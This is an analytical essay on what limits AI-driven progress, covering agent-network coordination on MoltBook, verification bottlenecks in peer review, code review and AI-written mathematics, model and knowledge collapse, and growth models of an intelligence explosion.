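These experiments concern small teams that had to work together. Agents on the social platform MoltBook did not have to. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed the platform's posts and comments from January to March 2026. Only 174,458 of the 1.6 million registered agents appear in the record, and 93.5 per cent of posts got no reply. About two-thirds of the agents showed at least one sign of belonging to a coordinated group of fake accounts, such as posting the same content or posting at the same moments, so there were probably far fewer independent agents than accounts.

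Lu and colleagues conclude that the shape of the network, rather than the agents' ability, holds the agents back. They scored how equally members took part in each discussion, from 0 to 1. MoltBook scored 0.41, because a few popular agents attracted comments from others who did not interact with each other. Reddit, the human platform most like MoltBook, scored 0.52, and people meeting face to face at a conference scored 0.69.

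Their main evidence that ability doesn't matter comes from experiments in which the researchers decided who would talk to whom, so the participation scores had to be nearly identical however able the models were. The researchers tested 22 models from ten companies, placing agents in pairs, in triangles, in groups of five or in a star around one central agent. Every model got the same score in the pairs and almost the same score in the other arrangements.

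In these fixed networks, the share of agents that adopted a norm ranged from about 0 with one model to about 1 with two others under identical conditions. The model therefore matters as well as the network. Adopting a norm is not a sign of ability, since a capable agent might have good reasons to reject it.

A simulation of agents that follow simple rules adds little support for the explanation. When 5 per cent of the agents started with a norm, it spread to more than 90 per cent of agents connected in pairs, but to less than 2 per cent of those in groups of three or five, where agents followed the majority. When 15 per cent started with the norm, it spread to 97 per cent of agents in groups of three. So in this model, a norm needs more early adopters to spread through groups than through pairs. This does not show that MoltBook's agents would solve problems better if they talked in groups.

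The *Superminds Test* gives better evidence that ability was not the main obstacle. Li and colleagues posted tasks on MoltBook from accounts that looked like any other agent's. The hardest tasks were expert-level exam questions, on which the agents' discussions did far worse than a leading model working alone. Other tasks required agents to combine facts from several comments, and the simplest required them only to count in turn. Most of the counting posts got no replies, and many of the replies ignored earlier comments. But agents that took part in the fact-combining tasks often did them correctly.

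These agents therefore had at least some of the ability they needed, but few used it. This doesn't establish that the network's shape was the cause, because the shape of MoltBook's network depends partly on whether agents decide to reply. Those decisions may depend on the model, the owner's instructions or which posts the platform shows each agent. To separate these causes, researchers would have to show the same agents different posts and run different models on the same platform.

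## Checking as the limit when information is cheap to produce

An AI agent can write a page in seconds, but checking it usually takes longer. Verification means finding out whether a claim or product is correct, by proof, test, experiment or review. If writing gets faster and verification does not, a network's progress increasingly depends on how much its members can check rather than how much they can produce.

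This worry predates language models. In *Complexity and Information Overload in Society*, Heylighen (2002) argued that technology creates new problems as it removes friction. He estimated that a courier on horseback delivered about 0.03 bits a second, and that the best fibre-optic cables of 2002 carried 100 billion times as much, while people's capacity to think about what they received stayed the same. Publishing had also once cost enough to keep out most of what was not worth reading. When it became almost free, that filter disappeared, leaving what the writer David Shenk called "data smog". Overloaded readers cannot simply skip the bad parts, because they have to read something to judge whether it is worth reading.

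Faster communication can also leave less time for correction. In one of Heylighen's examples, a computer virus doubles the number of infected machines every day. Engineers notice it after ten days, when it has infected about 1,000 machines, and have ten more days to act before it reaches a million. On a network twice as fast, they have five. A false claim that people copy without checking spreads in the same way.

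Heylighen also blamed overload for slow productivity growth after offices bought computers. That part of the argument is weaker, because organisations may have needed years to learn to use the machines, as they did with electricity.

### A queue of unchecked claims

Suppose a journal's referees can check 100 papers a month. If papers arrive at random and take varying times to check, the average paper is finished 1/(100 − a) months after it arrives, where a is the number arriving each month. The average time is a day and a half with 80 papers a month, six days with 95 and a month with 99. With 200 papers a month the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by 100 every month.

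The journal then has to let papers wait, check them less carefully or reject some unchecked. Suppose one paper in ten is wrong. A careful check takes a day and catches 90 per cent of wrong papers, while a quick one takes half a day and catches 50 per cent. The referees have 100 days a month between them, and the journal accepts every paper in which they find no mistake.

| Papers a month | What the journal does | Right papers accepted | Wrong papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that are wrong | Backlog after a year |
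|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Checks all carefully | 90 | 1 | 1.1% | 0 |
| 200 | Checks 100 carefully, the rest wait | 90 | 1 | 1.1% | 1,200 |
| 200 | Checks all quickly | 180 | 10 | 5.3% | 0 |
| 200 | Checks 100 carefully, accepts the rest | 180 | 11 | 5.8% | 0 |

When it receives twice as many papers, the journal either accepts no more right ones than before or accepts at least ten times as many wrong ones. Wrong papers do more harm when results build on each other. A new result that relies on 20 accepted papers, and fails if any of them is wrong, has an 80 per cent chance of holding up when 1.1 per cent of accepted papers are wrong, and only a 34 per cent chance when 5.3 per cent are.

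Quick checks are also becoming less reliable. Reviewers used to treat clear, thorough writing as a sign of months of careful work. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, points out that AI has ended this connection, since one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. He proposes that reviewers mostly disregard the prose, and expects AI to eventually write and review most papers.

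The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before formal review, has begun to turn papers away. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, so submissions roughly doubled in eight years and then again in two. Since October, each person may submit only two papers a month, and rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time (The Insider, 2026). *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that submissions still rose to about 42,000 in October. The limit restrains a few very prolific submitters, but it does not prevent growth from many people each writing slightly more.

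### More code and the same number of careful reviews

Software companies keep records of what they produce and who checks it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

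The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the requests also got larger, so people were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Some of the increase may have had other causes. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they attributed a gain of about 46 per cent to AI.

Because the company also had more developers, the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Careful reviewing per person hardly changed. The typical reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, but approved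 about twice as many without comment as before, so the extra code did not get careful human review.

Code changes that got a careful human review took longer to go through. Nine in ten were finished within about 63 hours before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026.

He and colleagues found no sign that more errors slipped through, although the journal example would lead us to expect it. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were not unusually likely to follow AI-written code with a repair. Perhaps the lost reviews had caught few errors, or the automated reviewers caught as many. Harm may also appear later, because these measures detect faults that show up quickly but miss code that works today and will be hard to change next year.

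Checking is only one of the steps between writing code and having software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier. The table shows how much each kind of output grew for developers who had adopted autocomplete, coding agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone.

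| Output | Level after adoption (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues explain this by treating AI output and human effort as complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other. At this elasticity, if a production step gives the two equal weight, doubling the AI output alone raises the result by 21 per cent, and increasing it without limit raises the result by only 26 per cent.

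More new apps appeared in online stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users had no time to find the good ones, and the data cannot separate these explanations. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Checking should limit mathematics less than other fields, because a computer can check a proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written on 372 problems. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each manuscript took a week to check, one expert would need almost 14 years to check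 them all.

About 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, according to the OpenAI repository cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them, on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI corrected fourteen more. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors found within a day.

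Readers also had to work out which results mattered. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. The list of abstracts alone ran to about 40 pages.

Lean confirms that a statement follows from its definitions, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they wanted. In September, OpenAI's model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and OpenAI published a written proof with a Lean version. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues then showed that the two proofs do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the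 problem, but by a different argument from the one in the written proof.

In October, the model proved that pure Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe nuclear forces, exists in a mathematically rigorous sense. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists compared about a million lines of Lean with the problem and accepted the result, though they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official prize problem explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties, but it does not dispute the code. No proof checker can settle this objection, because it concerns what the theorem means.

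A correct proof can also teach people very little. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166 pages on Navier-Stokes. How much this slows progress depends on who does the next work. A machine can use a checked theorem as a building block without knowing why it is true, but a mathematician who wants to apply the method elsewhere has to understand it.

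### Training on unchecked output

Unchecked text can also end up in the data that developers use to train the next model. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each successor on text that its predecessor had written. The output deteriorated, an effect called model collapse. Rare facts and phrasings disappeared first, because each model produced them less often than they appeared in its training data. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits.

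Later work found that the result depends on discarding the old data. Suppose a model estimates people's average height from 1,000 real measurements, with an expected squared error of one unit. Each successor gets 1,000 new heights generated by its predecessor.

1. If every model learns only from the newest batch, it inherits its predecessor's error and adds another unit from its own sample. After ten generations the error is 10 units, and it keeps growing.
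2. If every model learns from all the data so far, including the real measurements, the newest batch is only 1/k of the data at generation k. Its random error is therefore divided by k, and it adds 1/k² units to the squared error.
3. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which is 1.55 after ten generations and never goes above 1.65.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved a limit like this for a simple statistical model and saw the same pattern when they trained models of text, images and molecules. The limit prevents collapse but does not improve the model. With 10,000 real measurements the error would have fallen to 0.1 units, whereas 1,000 real and 9,000 invented ones leave it at 1.55, because the invented heights contain no new information about people.

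A small share of bad data can also limit accuracy, no matter how much data is collected. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) proves for a regression model that larger training sets may eventually stop helping if as little as 1 per cent of the training data is synthetic. Similarly, if 1 per cent of height measurements always come from a source that is 10 centimetres too high, the average ends up a millimetre too high however many people are measured.

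Checking can prevent this decline because the checker supplies information that the model lacked. If a model writes 100 attempted proofs and Lean accepts three, those three are new, reliable training data. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng and colleagues found that even an imperfect checker can be enough. How well text can be checked therefore matters more for training than whether a person or a machine wrote it.

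### When good advice reduces what everyone knows

Bad information is not the only risk. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe how accurate AI advice could reduce what a society knows. Their model works like this:

1. Good decisions need general knowledge, which people can share, and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor has to know how bonds work and how much risk she can afford. Each kind of knowledge makes the other more useful.
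2. The same effort produces both. While studying her own options, the investor learns things about bonds that would help others, but she ignores that benefit when she decides how hard to study.
3. An AI agent then tells her what to do in her own case. Her decisions are at least as good as before, so she studies less.
4. When many people do this, less new general knowledge reaches the shared pool.
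5. A smaller pool makes studying less rewarding, so people study even less.

An example with invented numbers shows how good AI advice could lead a society to lose its shared knowledge. Suppose a fifth of that knowledge goes out of date in each generation, and people add 20 units if studying is worthwhile and none otherwise. A society that keeps studying settles at 100 units, where it loses 20 and gains 20. Without AI, studying is worthwhile once the society has more than 40 units, so one with 60 climbs towards 100. If good AI advice raises the threshold to 80, a society with 90 units still climbs, but one with 60 sinks towards zero. If better advice raises it to 120, even a society with 100 units sinks towards zero.

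Acemoglu and colleagues prove that their model has the same three cases. They also find that welfare can be highest when the advice is only moderately accurate, so a regulator might want to make it less accurate on purpose. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help. In the model, reducing friction between people therefore makes society more resilient, while advice that replaces their effort makes it less resilient.

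The collapse needs several conditions:

- People's effort must respond strongly to how much it pays. If they had added 15 units instead of none, the pool would have settled at 75.
- The advice must be accurate enough to pass the threshold.
- People must be unable to separate learning about their own situation from learning general things. If they could, they might leave the first to AI and keep doing the second.
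- Data that AI generates must not be a perfect substitute for what people discover. If it is a partial substitute, the pool shrinks but does not empty.

The evidence so far covers only part of this argument. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study that found activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell after people began asking AI instead. This fits the third and fourth steps, but it doesn't show that programmers collectively know less. The last condition already looks doubtful in mathematics, where a model has added hundreds of results to the shared stock of knowledge. The danger seems greatest in fields where AI gives individuals good advice but cannot yet find and confirm new general knowledge by itself.

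### Can AI do the checking?

One objection to treating checking as the limit is that AI speeds up checking too. The backlog of unchecked claims depends only on the ratio of arriving claims to checking capacity. If AI makes both ten times as large, the backlog does not grow, and each claim waits a tenth as long.

OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem and 17 hours to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. If solving such problems became instant but formalising and verifying still took 17 hours, checking would be the limit, and the whole process would be only about six times as fast. But AI also does the formalising, so there is no reason to expect that part to keep taking 17 hours. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says that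 Lean lets mathematicians build on the work of people they have never met without having to trust them.

AI reviewers are also useful outside mathematics. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8 per cent were correct. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference that added AI reviews to human ones, 53.9 per cent of the people surveyed found the AI reviews useful and 20.2 per cent did not, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). About half also thought the AI review had missed something a human would have caught. The survey recorded opinions and didn't measure how many errors got through.

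The weakness of AI reviewers is that they tend to make the same criticisms as each other. Two of them made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two humans. A panel of three AI reviewers criticised 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that human reviewers criticised, but made only 46.3 per cent of the humans' specific criticisms.

Similarity does more damage when the reviewer is also a copy of the author. Suppose 10 claims in 100 are wrong, and a checker catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones. One independent checker leaves one wrong claim, and a second leaves 0.1. Now suppose a third of the wrong claims come from misunderstandings that the author and all the checkers share, so no checker catches them. One checker then leaves 4 wrong claims, and no number of further copies can bring this below 3.3. Correlated errors limit the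 accuracy of a crowd in the same way. Adding more checkers of the same kind shortens the queue without raising the quality of the claims that pass. A test that does not depend on any model's opinion, such as Lean or a laboratory measurement, avoids this limit.

### How cheaply each field can find the truth

How much AI can speed up checking therefore depends on what settles a question in the field.

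| Field | What settles a claim | What sets the pace | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A computer checks every step | Computing power, once the proof is in code | The statement may not mean what people think |
| Software | Tests, review and use | Minutes for tests, days for careful review | Faults that no test covers, or a product that nobody wants |
| Laboratory science | An experiment | The materials, cells or patients | The result may not hold elsewhere |
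| Strategy | How things turn out, often years later | Events | Nobody sees what another choice would have led to |

AI can help laboratory science by choosing better experiments and running many at once, but it cannot shorten a one-year follow-up of patients. A hundred trials run in parallel produce a hundred results after that year, but a trial whose design depends on one of those results has to wait for it. Such waits lengthen generation time, the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle.

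Strategy includes deciding which research to do, so it affects all the other fields. AI models are still weak at this kind of judgment. On the TASTE benchmark, they judge research proposals worse than experts do.

Experts' judgments of research proposals are opinions, so a model whose judgments differ could sometimes be right. This is hard to check, because most proposals take years to carry out and funders rarely pay for the ones that experts reject. Developers can train a model to prove theorems by rewarding every proof that the Lean proof checker accepts, but to train one to choose research, they have only a few slow results and the judgments of experts, who also disagree with one another.

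## Where friction and quality enter the mathematics of explosive growth

Slow tests, duplicated work and unreliable results all hold research back, but they don't all change its course in the same way. An equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 helps to tell them apart. Several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, examines these models in detail. In the form that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives, the equation is:

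rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- A is the level of technology, and the rate of improvement is how much A rises per unit of time. For AI, A usually means efficiency, or how much work a system can do with a given amount of computing power.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) measures the stepping-on-toes effect, the loss when many researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.41 times as much, and it takes four times the researchers to double it.
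- β (beta) measures the fishing-out effect, the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find. It is unrelated to the β in the formula for how much each extra AI agent adds.

Dividing the rate of improvement by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If β is 0.7 and the number of researchers is fixed, the growth rate falls to 62 per cent of its previous value each time A doubles. To keep the growth rate steady, a society would need 1.6 times as many researchers at every doubling if λ is 1, and 2.6 times as many if λ is 0.5.

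### When AI does the research

If AI systems do all the research, better technology also supplies more researchers. With computing power C, the amount of AI labour is C × A, because a system that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

A larger A now adds researchers, which raises the exponent by λ, but it also makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which lowers the exponent by β. If C stays fixed, growth is singular when the exponent is above 1, exponential when it is exactly 1, and continues forever at a falling percentage rate when it is below 1. Growth is therefore singular only if λ is greater than β.

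Ord points out that this describes an explosion in efficiency, with ever more copies of a system that is no smarter than before. He regards it as a rough lower bound, because the copies could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Friction in δ and friction in λ

Some friction slows every researcher by the same proportion, however many there are. If everyone loses half the day waiting for test results, or if half of all results are wrong at random, progress and δ both halve. Other friction grows with the number of researchers, which lowers λ. Researchers repeat each other's work, spend time on messages or, if they are copies of one model, make the same mistakes.

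The table compares the two, with β at 0.7 throughout. In the columns with full δ, A starts at 1 and grows at an initial rate that would multiply it by 2.7 in a year. The entries are the years A takes to reach each level.

| Level of A | λ = 1, exponent 1.3 | λ = 1, exponent 1.3, half the δ | λ = 0.5, exponent 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.66 | 3.33 | 2.92 |
| 1,000 | 2.91 | 5.83 | 14.9 |
| 1 million | 3.28 | 6.56 | 74.2 |
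| Infinity | 3.33 | 6.67 | Never |

Halving δ doubles every waiting time, but growth is still singular. Halving λ slows growth less at first, with A reaching 10 in 2.92 years, compared with 3.33 years when δ is halved. But growth is then no longer singular, and a millionfold improvement takes 74 years.

Assuming a constant λ may also overstate growth. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.1, a 1 per cent increase in a group of ten raises its effective number by about 0.47 per cent, but the same increase in a group of 100 raises it by only 0.08 per cent. These figures correspond to λ, and they fall towards zero as the group grows. Under Amdahl's law, work that must be done in sequence also pushes λ towards zero. If a growing population of AI researchers worked on one problem in one way, λ would therefore eventually fall below any positive β. It would fall much less if they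 spread out over many separate problems.

Friction can also raise β. If new work relies on more and more earlier results, researchers have more to learn, and an unnoticed error in any of those results can invalidate the new work. Both problems grow with the stock of knowledge, just as the fishing-out effect does. If λ is 1, a rise in β from 0.7 to 1.1 would lower the exponent from 1.3 to 0.9.

### Ord's theorem on generation time

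Jones's equation assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately, but somebody has to design, train and test a system before it can help build the next one. The time this cycle takes is the generation time. Ord compares the cycle to the howl of feedback between a microphone and its speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap each time.

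Suppose A rises by some finite amount on each trip, and each trip takes some time. Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions for singular growth:

1. For growth to be singular, A has to pass every finite level before some date.
2. A finite number of trips can only add a finite amount, so infinitely many trips must fit in before that date. The generation times must therefore shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about infinitely many steps.
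3. Infinitely many trips are still not enough if the gains shrink so fast that their sum is finite, as in ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ... The gains must add up to infinity, which Ord calls the boundlessness condition.
4. If both conditions hold, growth is singular. If either fails, it is not, and doing very well on one cannot make up for failing the other.

The Zeno condition requires the trip times to have a finite sum, which is stricter than requiring them to shrink toward zero. If the trips take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total grows without limit. Only finitely many trips then fit into any finite period (about 12,400 in the first ten years), so growth cannot be singular even if every trip multiplies A by an enormous factor. If the nth trip instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, all the trips together take about 101 years, and growth is singular even if the nth trip adds only 1/n to A.

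If generation time has any minimum, even one second, only finitely many trips fit before a given date, so the Zeno condition fails. Singular growth is then impossible for any values of λ and β, including the case in the table where the exponent is 1.3.

### What a floor still allows

Growth can be fast even when singular growth is ruled out. If every trip takes 30 days and adds A² to A, then starting from 1, A reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in 150 days. Limiting the speed of growth requires a maximum gain per trip as well as a minimum trip length.

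The next table assumes that each trip raises A by 10 per cent.

| Shortest possible trip | Growth in a year | Time for a millionfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3.2-fold | 12 years |
| 7 days | about 140-fold | 2.8 years |
| 1 day | about 10^15-fold | 145 days |

A floor of 30 days limits growth to 3.2-fold a year. That is close to the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take as the historical rate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, so this loop would add little to what people have already managed. With a floor of one day, some other limit, such as the supply of chips or the best possible algorithm, would almost certainly stop growth first.

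Real loops vary in length. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, finding a better way to train models takes months, and changing the software that gives a model its tools and instructions takes seconds. He expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else about the system changes. A loop that has to wait for a physical experiment or a slow check cannot be shorter than that wait.

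Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, has given a clue to how long one trip around the loop now takes. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, he said that the gains in the company's latest models came largely from bets it had made six or seven months earlier. If that is one full trip, there are fewer than two a year, and tenfold growth a year would require a gain of about 3.5-fold per trip. But a laboratory works on many improvements at once and some produce gains sooner, so this is at best a rough figure for the slower loops.

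### The phases of an explosion

Ord combines a floor on generation time with a ceiling on A to describe how an explosion might go:

1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work. Generation time falls, so the growth rate rises and growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation time reaches its floor. If each trip still raises A by the same percentage, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
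4. A approaches its ceiling and growth slows, so that the whole curve looks like a stretched S.

Suppose the first trip takes 90 days, each later one is 10 per cent shorter, and each raises A by 10 per cent. With no minimum trip time, infinitely many trips would fit into 900 days, so A would reach infinity by then. If no trip can take less than nine days, that floor takes effect after 22 trips, on day 811, when A has risen only eightfold. From then on, A grows about 48-fold a year, compared with about 1.5-fold a year at the starting pace.

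An observer in this example would see growth speed up for more than two years and might fit a curve that ends in a singularity, but the pattern would break 89 days before the predicted date. Ord concludes that no measurement over a finite period can confirm or rule out singular growth without strong assumptions about what comes next. If monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 per cent continued in the same pattern, A would stay finite at every date, even though the growth looks explosive.

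Ord doesn't think this makes an explosion safe. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Estimates of λ and β

Singular growth in the continuous model requires the ratio λ/β to be above 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated this ratio for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. Their best data came from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test each proposed change. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, using 255 measurements of the program's efficiency between 2013 and 2024 and the number of tests its developers ran each day.

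| Field | Estimated λ/β | Range with 90 per cent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes a ratio below 1. The chess range, approximated from the standard error of 0.15, also includes values above 1, so even the best data do not settle whether growth would be singular.

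The estimates outside chess are weaker still. Each uses a single figure for total progress over many years and measures research effort by the number of people who published papers on the subject. The central estimates of λ alone were between 1.3 and 2.1, although the stepping-on-toes effect should keep it at or below 1. For computer vision, λ could be anywhere from 0.3 to 6. The data therefore constrain the ratio only slightly and hardly constrain λ, which is where friction between researchers would show up.

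λ is hard to measure because, when research effort and technology both grow steadily, a high λ with a high β fits the data as well as a low λ with a low β. In the American data that Bloom and colleagues used to argue that ideas are getting harder to find, research effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes 67 years of data only about as useful as three for separating the two exponents. They could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that adding researchers made no difference.

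*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects older studies of patents and national economies, which estimate the exponent on research effort at 0.10 to 0.85. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default ratio of 1.25 for software, citing Erdil and colleagues, but allows for about a tenfold range of uncertainty in β.

All these figures come from research in which people did most or all of the thinking. AI systems doing research could have a lower λ if they repeat each other's mistakes, or a higher one if they coordinate better. The chess estimate measures the effect of adding tests, not researchers.

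### When thinking has to wait for experiments

Testing an idea for training AI takes computing power as well as labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether researchers can make up for fewer experiments by thinking more. If they can, by choosing their experiments better, the condition for singular growth is still that λ exceeds β. If every idea eventually needs a large test, extra AI researchers soon have to wait for the same machines and add almost nothing. Growth would then be singular only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find as technology advanced. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion by themselves.

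They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which is above 1 when each can easily replace the other. Their data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. In one version of their model, the elasticity was 2.58. In another, where experiments have to grow along with the largest models, it was −0.10. The true elasticity cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whether limited computing power would stop an explosion therefore depends on which version is right, which cannot be determined from these data.

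Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company and year, and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. A constant error in this ratio would not matter, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with about 90 per cent of research and development computing going to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs.

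### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating λ separately. They ask whether AI progress would speed up by itself if companies added no more staff or computing power, which requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

1. The first is the return to research, which is λ/β. They set it at 1, because training efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown about threefold a year.
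2. The second is how much better models get when efficiency improves. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency rises 2.7-fold.
3. The third is how much each point on the index adds to research effort. For the product to exceed 1, it has to add at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points on the index since early 2025, or 9 per cent a point. Multiplying 9 per cent by 6.5 gives about 0.6, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.6 per cent to research effort, rather than the 1 per cent assumed in the equation for fully automated research.

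Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the effect per point is rising. An average over 16 points could be much lower than the effect of the most recent ones. If productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, each point would have added 19 per cent.

The threshold is uncertain. Erdil and colleagues warn about estimating λ/β by dividing one growth rate by another, which for chess gave 2.4 instead of 0.83. If λ/β is 0.83, the threshold rises from 15 to 19 per cent, and if it is 1.44, as in computer vision, the threshold falls to 11 per cent. The calculation also leaves out generation time, so passing the threshold would mean that growth was speeding up, not that it would become infinite.

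### How fast AI is improving now

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to unpublished data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. It saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months but had little confidence in that finding. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

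The pace would double in the second of Ord's phases, but a doubling could also be a single step up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a 90 per cent acceleration in April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason at length. One new technique can apparently produce nearly as large a change as the one METR found.

We cannot infer the exponents from the speed-up either. Suppose A rose tenfold while its growth rate rose 1.9-fold, and β is 0.5. The increasing difficulty of finding ideas would alone have cut the growth rate by a factor of 3.2, so L^λ must have risen sixfold. That could mean six times as much research labour with λ at 1, or 36 times as much with λ at 0.5. Telling these apart requires knowing how much labour the AI systems contributed, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on that. They do cite OpenAI's statement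 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so a 36-fold rise in AI labour is not far-fetched.

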